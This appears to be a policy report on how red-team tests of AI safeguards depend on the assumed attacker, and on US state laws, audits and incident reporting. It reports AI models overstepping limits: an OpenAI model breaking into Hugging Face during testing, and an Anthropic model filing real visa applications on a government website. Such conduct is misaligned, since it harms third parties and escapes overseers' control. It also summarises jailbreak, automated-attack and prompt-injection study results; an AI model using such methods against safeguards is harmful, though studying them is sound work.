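| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely to work as the random ones on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the expert mostly exploited the same weak points the random search had found, and both methods ranked the models in the same order. A weak attacker may therefore be enough to tell which of two models is easier to break, even though it badly understates how easy they are to break.

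The zeros need more caution. Neither attacker adapted to the model's answers, because Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods as too expensive to run at this scale. Finding nothing in 1,000 random tries is also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, hundreds of thousands might still work.

FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the headline figures assume a "low-effort attacker". The costs also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's own tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. Even if taken literally, $14,000 is less than half the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice, so matching the best two models in this test would not show that a model can resist that novice.

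### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was published in December 2025. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The report compares two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second model took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. If testers had assumed an equally skilled attacker who gives up after an hour, the first model would have failed and the second would have passed. With a ten-hour limit, both would have failed.

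The attacker's goal can matter as much as the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AISI team's work, Davies (2025) said that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have concentrated their strongest defenses on a narrow set of biological dangers. A company could truthfully report that its model resisted experts for hours, but a reader worried about fraud would learn almost nothing from that report.

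Davies called the time it takes to break a model "a pretty rough metric". That time depends on the skill of one team, which gets better with practice and can reuse what it learned from earlier models. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it has not measured this.

Hours of testing are even harder to interpret when the attack is automated. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a prototype of new filters for its models had resisted thousands of hours of human red-teaming. A year later, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* put the total at more than 3,700 hours, during which one attack fully succeeded. AISI then beat the filters with an automated attack that cost about $330 to run. The attack raised the average score for harmful detail in the model's answers to a set of biological questions from 0% to 25.5%,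 and to 68% with some basic extra prompting.

An attacker could not have done the same with only $330, because AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. The attack also needed about 660,000 queries. AISI noted that its similar attack on an OpenAI filter used accounts exempt from bans, and that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account closed. The result shows that 3,700 hours of human effort was a poor guide to what a skilled team with automation could do. It does not show that Anthropic's filters fail against the attackers they are meant to stop, who are less skilled and can make fewer queries. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since added defenses against the method.

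### Thousands of attackers at once

Public contests draw attackers with a wide range of skills. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes, run on Gray Swan AI's platform and sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents, based on 22 models, to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. Only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded (more than 62,000), but every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behavior the contestants targeted.

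The results also depended on how the attacker reached the agent. People chatting directly with an agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those who hid instructions in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1%. The two groups did not attempt exactly the same tasks, but the gap was wider for forbidden actions alone, at 4.2% against 36.8%. An agent that looks safe when its users attack it directly may be much less safe when it reads material from someone else.

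The organizers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single try broke 20% to 60% of the rules tested, depending on the model, and ten tries broke nearly all of them for most models. Someone with no talent for jailbreaking but a copy of those attacks would have done far better than the average contestant, so lack of skill may be little obstacle once good attacks circulate.

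A smaller contest shows how much individual testers differ. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzes a 10-day event run by HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box. Of 217 active players, about 98% solved the first challenge but only about 34% solved the last. A company that hired one of these players at random to test the last defense would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of hearing that it held. Some players may have lacked time or interest rather than skill, but a company's tester could fail for the same reasons.

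### Chat access, fine-tuning and stolen weights

An attacker who holds a model's weights avoids much of the work described so far. AISI found that it could break open-weight models, which anyone can download, much faster than well-defended closed ones (15 times faster, according to the published summary of Davies's talk). Someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, as can a thief who steals a closed model's weights.

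That comparison does not isolate the effect of access, because the open and closed models were different models, and some developers of open models may have put less work into safety. AISI also found that some closed models could be broken about as quickly as the open ones.

Open weights also reduce the skill an attacker needs. In *Security Stress Test*, an assessment of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FAR.AI warned that people could reuse a single attack across many requests without changing it. A low-skilled user would only need to find a copy of the attack.

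There is less evidence on fine-tuning. In October 2026, AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. This safeguard was effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A tester could therefore conclude that it worked when using the model as released, but might conclude the opposite after training the model further. AISI has also warned that companies' own fine-tuning services can introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix, which matters for customers who have no access to the weights.

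### Novices and experts using the same models

An attacker's skill affects how much they gain from a model, as well as whether they can get past its safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest, with either several leading 2025 models or only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%.

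Novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. On a virology test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The comparison was uneven because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no model. It therefore doesn't show that expertise no longer matters, and an expert with a model might have beaten both groups.

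The novices often did worse with the models than the models did alone. On a set of molecular biology questions, the novices averaged about 25%, while a model alone scored about 49%. An evaluator who tested only the model would have overestimated what these users could achieve with it. A model's value also depends partly on what else the attacker has. On one long virology task, model access made no clear difference, perhaps because the researchers had already given everyone the key scientific paper.

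Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. But some of the 57 had experience testing models or writing prompts, and novices without that experience might have struggled more.

Success on a computer may not carry over to a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which novices worked on biological tasks in a physical lab. Novices with access to models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than those without, although they tended to get further through the steps. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. AISI reported that non-experts using models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with people using only the internet.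 It also reported, in less detail, that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. All these studies used much weaker models than those available in late 2026, so the gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out may have narrowed since.

In hacking tests, a model's results depend partly on how skillfully the operator sets it up. AISI's experts spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model and raised its success on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best setup reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimized one needed. In 2026, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes an agent's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A capability test with a low limit may therefore measure what a poorly funded attacker could do, even if the evaluators did not intend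 to imitate one.

### What a success rate leaves out

An attacker who gets an answer from a model has much more to do before causing harm. AISI cautions that its jailbreak figures do not measure whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could understand it. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct, so some could have misled an attacker. An attacker with a correct answer would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to avoid getting caught.

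Stronger attackers may also be rarer. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and only 10 have the skill and patience to defeat its safeguards. A red team could accurately report that the safeguards failed if it imitated those 10, or that they held if it imitated the other 990. The risk depends on how much damage each group could do with the model's help, which neither test measures.

Rarity is less reassuring if the 10 share what they find. When AISI broke a model in 10 minutes, it used an attack that someone else had already published. Testing against a strong attacker is therefore sensible even for a company worried mainly about beginners, at least where attacks are easy to copy. The argument is weaker for methods like AISI's automated one, which took experts weeks to reproduce.

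### Reading a reported success rate

A company could truthfully publish different success rates for the same test, so anyone reading a rate in a transparency report needs to know which attempts the company counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes another Gray Swan contest, in which 464 people attacked 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 3.2% if measured against all 271,588 attempts, but 12.8% if measured against only the 67,634 that participants formally submitted for judging.

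A test's result also depends on how it defines success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a newer version of Anthropic's filters, reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. An attacker who needed only one or two answers might have been satisfied with an attempt the test counted as a failure. The grader can also make mistakes. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human judgments, it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

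A reader also needs a baseline to judge how much an attack changes a system's behavior. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, tests systems with and without publicly known jailbreaks and reports the difference. If a system gives safe responses 95% of the time normally and 75% under attack, the gap is 20 percentage points. That gap is more informative than the 75% alone, but it applies only to attackers who use public methods. The defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had often done well against such attackers.

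The remaining facts concern the attacker and the version of the product under attack. A company could report most of them in a few lines. For example, it might write that ten experienced jailbreakers who knew how its filters worked each spent 40 hours on the same 50 biological requests, using the public product but without account bans. In this example, their best attack got detailed answers to six requests, compared with 48 when the safeguards were off. That might reassure someone worried about a lone beginner, but someone worried about a foreign intelligence service would still want to know what happened when the testers had more time or access to the model's weights.

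## Can a regulator or auditor show that a test was too weak?

A regulator in California or New York can show that a developer tested less than it promised, or that it misled the public about the results. Showing that a test was too weak is much harder, because neither state has set a minimum strength for tests. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but its auditors will mainly check whether a developer obeyed the law and followed its own framework.

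### Grounds for a penalty

In both California and New York, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer on four grounds. The table draws on the enacted text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), and on the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate.

| | California | New York, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Failing to publish or send officials a compliant document | The same |
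| Framework | Failing to comply with its own frontier AI framework | The same |
| Statements | Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about following the framework | The same |
| Incidents | Failing to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | Failing to report one within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

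If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The penalties are small for large frontier developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for that category. Three violations could cost up to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, but neither law defines how to count violations. A misleading sentence that appears in three reports might be one violation or three. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but neither law sets a penalty for their violations.

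The rule on misleading statements applies beyond the documents a developer has to publish, so a developer could also break it in a blog post or an interview. It exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and "was reasonable under the circumstances". The exception doesn't cover an honest but careless claim, or a defensible claim that the company didn't believe.

### A developer that tests only against novices

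Suppose a large developer, Cedar, writes in its framework that it tests its safeguards against people with no training in biology. Twenty testers each spend 40 hours posing as such people, and none gets usable instructions for a weapon. Cedar publishes an accurate summary. Six months later, three trained microbiologists get past the same safeguards and release a pathogen with the model's help, killing 60 people.

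None of the four grounds clearly applies. Cedar published its documents, followed its framework and described its tests truthfully. The deaths are a critical safety incident, so Cedar has to report them, but it meets that duty if it reports them on time. The attorney general could argue that a framework that ignores experts is not a "compliant document", but the law requires a developer to describe its approach to assessing risk, which Cedar did.

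Small changes to the facts would give the state a better case.

| Change to the facts | Ground that might apply |
|---|---|
| The framework promised tests by trained biologists, but Cedar used only novices | Breaking its own framework |
| The framework promised tests against "relevant threat actors" | Breaking its own framework, if the state can prove that experts were relevant |
| Cedar wrote that its safeguards "prevent misuse" and did not mention novices | Making a misleading statement, unless the exception applies |
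| Cedar left the results out of its transparency report | Failing to publish a compliant document |
| Cedar learned of the attack and waited three weeks to report it | Failing to report an incident |

The third row comes closest to letting a court judge the strength of a test. If an employee had warned Cedar that a specialist could get through in an hour, the company would struggle to show good faith. If Cedar had never asked a specialist to try, it might have honestly believed its claim, and the state would have to argue that the belief was unreasonable because a careful developer would have checked. OpenAI and Anthropic describe expert attackers in their public policies, so it would be hard for Cedar to argue that nobody in the industry had considered them.

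Even then, the court would ask whether the tests supported what Cedar had claimed, and Cedar can protect itself by claiming less. "Novices failed in our tests" is much safer than "our safeguards prevent misuse", and more useful to readers because it identifies the assumed attacker. But a cautious lawyer might prefer a short, bland summary with almost no information about the testers. This carries some risk because omitting a crucial fact can make a statement misleading, but it leaves the state little to challenge.

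The victims' families might have a better case than the state. Both laws leave other legal duties in place, so the families could sue Cedar for negligence, and a court would then ask whether the company had taken reasonable care. Both states' legislatures found that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A plaintiff could cite this finding, although it creates no duty. Under New York's law, Cedar could still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and it would no doubt name the microbiologists.

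### What an Illinois auditor would check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers do not need a framework or an audit until 2028. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as built on the same template. The Illinois framework covers the same ten subjects as California's, in almost the same words, so it also leaves the choice of attacker to the developer.

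The main addition is the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents it as a move from transparency to verification, because the state will no longer depend only on developers' own reports. How much the auditors will verify depends on section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit "compliance with the requirements of this Section".

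Section 10 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to look at any tests the framework promises. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The report need not assess whether the tests were strong enough. If Cedar's framework promised tests against novices and its records show 800 hours of them, the auditor should find that Cedar complied, even if the auditor thinks a biologist would have succeeded in an afternoon.

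There is a good argument for a broader reading. Section 10 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who checks compliance with the whole section has to consider whether the developer's public claims are misleading. If Cedar claimed that its safeguards would stop terrorists, the auditor would have to check whether tests against novices supported that claim. The act also requires auditors to have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Auditors would have little need for that expertise if they only had to confirm that the developer had posted its documents.

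Section 17 offers weaker support. It lets Illinois accept federal rules in place of its own if those rules require audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting" that are at least equivalent to the ones Illinois requires. That wording suggests the legislators expected Illinois auditors to examine the risk assessment itself. But section 17 seems to describe the Illinois audit only loosely, because it includes incident reporting, a section 15 duty outside the audit's stated scope.

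The required contents of the report are a minimum, so an auditor could add an opinion on the tests. An auditor might be reluctant to do so, however, because the developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work. The act forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other and does not allow payment to depend on the results, but an auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluation group METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, as quoted in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

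An Illinois auditor will at least see far more than the public does. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though it can require review at its offices and forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report has to explain the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, so readers may be able to tell whether the auditor studied the test records or only the company's policies.

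A developer that skips the audit faces penalties on the same scale as New York's. An unfavorable audit could give the attorney general evidence that the developer did not follow its framework, though the result is not itself a violation.

### Why the 2026 intrusions did not count as incidents

A real attack or escape can be the best evidence that a test was too weak, as OpenAI found when its model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. A regulator that received reports of all such events could compare them with the developer's earlier assessments. But according to Pho, California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

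SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorization, and the result is death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

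The Hugging Face intrusion does not appear to have injured anyone, so it does not seem to qualify as theft of weights or loss of control, which both require an injury. It also does not appear to have caused $1 billion in damage, the threshold for a catastrophic risk when nobody is hurt.

The deception category comes closest to covering the intrusion because it does not require any injury, but it does require the model to have used deception against its own developer. An agent that finds a gap in its test environment and goes through it may not have deceived anyone. If the agent also hid its activity from OpenAI's monitors, the state would have a stronger argument, but it would still have to show that the behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

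The law's exclusion for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" fits an escape poorly. A test of hacking ability is designed to elicit hacking, but the testers usually do not want the model to deceive them or attack a real company.

In a milder case, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, a model it was testing could not load a practice copy of a US government form, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Nobody was hurt, so the episode probably fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, even though it revealed a flaw in the test, which had not prevented the model from reaching the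 real website.

New York and Illinois copied California's four categories almost word for word, so their laws would have excluded the same events. Their 72-hour deadlines will let officials learn of a catastrophe sooner but won't help them learn of a near miss.

Even a qualifying report might reveal little about testing. California's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form does not have to cover who the attacker was or whether earlier tests had covered such an attacker. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, but the Office of Emergency Services must combine the reports and remove the companies' names.

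GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent intrusions through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI says that EU rules do not require an independent investigation and that the voluntary investigations of some incidents were too limited to answer important questions. One such question is whether a stronger test would have revealed the danger in advance.

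Federal officials have also begun asking for reports. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a disclosure process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

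Federal guidance could gain legal force through California's law. If the Office of Emergency Services decides that a federal document sets reporting standards at least as strict as SB 53's, a developer can choose to follow that document instead. A developer that does so violates SB 53 if it fails to meet the federal standard, even if the federal government treats the standard as voluntary.

### Complaints and lawsuits so far

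As of early December 2026, no court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. The most prominent complaints are about OpenAI.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The Midas Project argued that the company's own safety framework therefore required safeguards against misbehavior by the model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

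The allegation was that OpenAI had broken its own framework. Such a breach is the most promising ground for a case about testing or safeguards, because the state can compare a written promise with what the company did. But if a framework can be read two ways, a company that follows the more convenient reading can argue that it complied and that any statement it made about complying was reasonable.

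In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, Lost Coast Outpost reported. It is unclear whether the suit relies on SB 53. A claim that OpenAI failed to report the Hugging Face intrusion would conflict with the state's earlier statement that the company did not have to report it. SB 53 would still allow claims that OpenAI broke its framework or misled the public about risk, and the attorney general can use other laws.

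### Can disclosure take the place of verification?

Critics of SB 53 object that it relies on developers' accounts of their own work. The act itself gives officials no power to inspect test records and does not require developers to keep them. The attorney general might be able to get more information through a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to bring one.

Defenders of the law can reply that it has other ways to expose bad practice. The California legislature called whistleblower protections and public information "key instruments to increase transparency" in its findings. A company that lies about its tests risks a penalty, and its employees can report the lie. Outsiders can also attack a model once it is public, as researchers at FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute have done. If they easily break a model the developer claimed was secure, the attorney general could begin an investigation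 from that result.

This reply is convincing for dishonest developers, but much less so for an honest developer with a weak test. Cedar told no lies, and its employees had nothing hidden to expose. Outsiders could show that experts can break Cedar's safeguards, but Cedar never claimed otherwise. Outsiders also cannot attack a model that a company uses only in-house.

The whistleblower rules have a similar limit. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that should include most staff red-teamers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A weak test is not in itself a violation, so the employee would need evidence of danger. A red-teamer who had seen a chemist get past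 the safeguards would probably have enough evidence, while one who only thought the company should have hired a chemist might not.

An employee who qualifies has strong protection. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. Companies often hire contractors as outside testers, and these contractors may be the first to notice that they had too little time or access, but the rules do not clearly cover them. New York's amended act has no whistleblower provisions.

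### California's steps toward outside verification

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a way to certify "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the auditors assess whether AI systems comply with state law, while the verification organizations can assess models for safety and risk. The auditors could therefore probably challenge Cedar's choice of attacker no more than an auditor in Illinois could. The verification organizations have much more room to conclude that a test was inadequate, though developers do not yet have to submit to a review.

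On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for verification organizations, with a further deadline of December 1, 2027, that appears to cover the rules for auditors. It also asked the agency to consult national experts and advise on four possible changes to the law:

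- placing verification organizations inside large developers' labs to carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- having outsiders verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control events like those of the summer.

The proposal for outside verification would address the problem in Cedar's case most directly. Reviewers would apply standards that a verification organization had found adequate, so they could reject a risk assessment because it considered only novices. The proposal would also give private organizations much of the power to decide what counts as a strong test. These organizations might set different standards, and a developer free to choose among them would have reason to prefer the most lenient.

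The agency's recommendations, published on November 18, would give the state a larger role. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It would license the verification organizations and could revoke the license of one that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning the evaluations itself, so that developers could not choose a lenient reviewer. The main recommendations, as the governor's office summarized them, leave open whether the baseline standards would specify an attacker or a minimum amount of testing.

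Other recommendations would give officials better evidence. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, which would help outside red-teamers who thought a test was too weak.

None of this is law yet. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He also said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing. He did not name the lawmakers, but Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed state safety standards and mandatory safety evaluations. The new legislature takes office on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who may have to decide whether to call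 a special session on the bills, has said he wants to put "robust standards" and "independent verification" into law.

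## Should the law define the attacker?

A statute probably shouldn't describe an attacker in detail, because legislators would struggle to keep the description current. But the law could reasonably require developers to disclose which attacker each test assumed, and let an agency set the weakest attacker that developers may assume when testing for the worst dangers. The usual arguments for leaving testing to developers are mostly objections to prescribing a method, and they apply less strongly to a rule that covers only the attacker's skill, access and budget.

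### The case for leaving it open

Much of the reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047. The report set out the "trust but verify" approach, in which the state relies on developers' expertise and others check their claims. It took no position on any bill.

Supporters of this approach also point to the speed of change. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by GovAI researchers, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious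 harm.

Safeguards change quickly, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it compared two models released six months apart. A law written in 2024 might have defined the attacker as a lone person typing prompts into a chat window. That definition would have excluded the automated attackers that OpenAI now uses to test its models.

However, some parts of an adversary specification go out of date much faster than others. A doctorate in microbiology means roughly what it did ten years ago, while the software an attacker can buy changes from month to month. California's SB 53 already includes computing and revenue thresholds, which a state department must review every year. Bommasani and colleagues regard such thresholds as imperfect but necessary, provided that officials can revise the numbers and replace the measure if it stops working. The pace of change is therefore a good reason to keep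 the details out of a statute, but not to stop an agency from setting and updating them.

The argument from expertise is also only partly right. Developers know how their models behave, and they can study the accounts they ban. They may know much less about how a terrorist group recruits chemists or what a foreign intelligence service would pay for model weights, which are subjects for police and intelligence agencies. Bommasani and colleagues themselves write that developers alone are "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". OpenAI, for example, misjudged the model that broke into Hugging Face.

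A published specification could also help attackers. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security. They want more care with specific vulnerabilities, including advance notice to anyone who can fix them. "Ten biologists, 40 hours each" is a general detail. A determined group might learn from it that 500 hours would exceed anything the company had tried, but it would not learn how to spend those hours.

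The most serious objection to defining the attacker in law is that companies may test against only that attacker. A company with a limited budget will spend it on the test the law requires. It may also train its model on the official attacks, so that the model passes the test without becoming much safer. OpenAI guarded against this by testing Astra partly with unfamiliar attackers.

Developers already choose their own upper limit, though, and neither California nor New York sets a minimum. A rule could also specify the attacker's resources, such as skill and time, and leave the methods open. A developer can train a model to resist 500 known jailbreaks, but would find it much harder to train one to resist ten experienced people who each have 40 hours and may try anything.

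### The case for a defined attacker

Prominent proposals for stronger testing mostly do not call for the law to define a particular attacker. Gekker and colleagues treat improving specifications as a security project for experts, and Ee and colleagues warned NIST against prescribing exact methods.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for independent auditors with deep access to companies' private information. The auditors would verify developers' claims and compare developers' practices with relevant standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that can withstand deception. An auditor judging whether a red team was strong enough would need a standard describing the attacker the team had to match.

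Developers' results would be easier to compare if the law defined a common attacker. Comparing success rates means little when each developer chooses its own attacker, because a defense that stops fixed attacks may fail against adaptive ones. Even with a defined attacker, results would not be fully comparable, since two teams with the same credentials can differ greatly in talent. One team could test every model, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that states could use federal AI institutions for standardized evaluations. Those institutions have since lost staff and influence, so California might have to pay for its own.

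Testing every model against the same crude attacker could still be useful for comparison, since FAR.AI's random search ranked models in the same order as its human expert did. A state could therefore publish a rough ranking without first settling which attacker is most realistic. It would have to warn readers that an expert might still easily break the top-ranked model.

Defining the attacker would also leave developers less room to choose a weak one. Imitating a weak attacker takes fewer resources, produces better headline results and lets developers make fewer promises that they might break.

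Bommasani and colleagues expect publicity to have the opposite effect. If companies disclose their safety measures and others verify them, any company that falls short of best practice should attract scrutiny, which would create a "race to the top". That is plausible for measures readers can see, but a company gains little by testing against a stronger attacker if its published summary looks the same as its rival's. They cite a 2024 index on which major developers averaged only 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks.

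The remaining argument concerns enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". If the law defined the attacker, an auditor could check whether the red team had included three biologists, whether they had fine-tuning access, and whether they had worked for 200 hours.

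Auditors might count whatever is easiest to count. Three biologists who spent 200 hours on half-hearted prompts would then satisfy the rule. Clymer and colleagues try to prevent this by having the developer pay testers well enough to try hard, but effort would be harder for a regulator to measure than hours.

Bommasani and colleagues offer building codes as an example of highly prescriptive rules that work. California limits the height of a household stair to 7.5 inches and builders still build homes, so exact rules need not stop an industry from growing. The example is less helpful for judging whether exact rules would make AI safe, because attackers, unlike people climbing stairs, look for ways around the rules.

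### How the nuclear regulator describes an attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, has described an attacker in its rules since 1979. It calls this description a "design basis threat". Plants must be able to defend against this attacker "with high assurance", according to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

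The public text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* section on nuclear security, covers most parts of an adversary specification:

- **Goal:** sabotage that releases radiation, or theft of material usable in a weapon.
- **Skill:** thorough training, including military skills, and a willingness to kill or die.
- **Knowledge:** enough to identify the equipment or locations that matter.
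- **Access:** help from an insider, who may disable alarms or simply pass on information.
- **Resources:** automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, land and water vehicles, and vehicle bombs.

The text also lists "a cyber attack" but does not describe the hacker. The regulator has decades of experience describing attackers, yet it has published the least about the kind most like an AI company's adversaries.

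The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of their bombs in restricted documents that only people with clearance and a need to know may read. The NRC can update these documents after a threat review without changing the rule, as long as the changes stay within the rule's wording (*Design Basis Threat*, 2007).

To decide how many attackers a nuclear plant should expect, the NRC analyzed the size of the groups behind hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones. It also studied terrorists' training manuals and the much smaller number of attacks on protected sites. Critics wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The NRC replied that official sources counted that day's attacks differently. One US government report described four separate but coordinated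 hijackings, while the FBI described a single act by four teams.

Two of the NRC's choices in 2007 bear directly on AI testing. It removed the phrases "several persons" and "small group" from the public rule because they were too subjective. The same objection applies to "relevant threat actors". It also let the attackers in its mock assaults study a plant's defenses and then decide whether to attack as one group or several. Plants face these exercises every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). The NRC thus fixes the attackers' means but lets them choose their tactics, which reduces the risk that a plant will prepare for only one kind of assault.

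The NRC sets the threat at the largest attack that a private security force can reasonably be expected to stop, rather than at the worst case. It left out attacks from the air because stopping them would require military weapons. About 820 of the 919 public comments had called for steel shields or similar barriers against aircraft. An AI law could draw a similar line by expecting developers to resist criminal gangs and leaving part of the defense against leading intelligence services to the government. But somebody would have to provide that defense, and the NRC acknowledged that it could not order the military to protect a nuclear plant.

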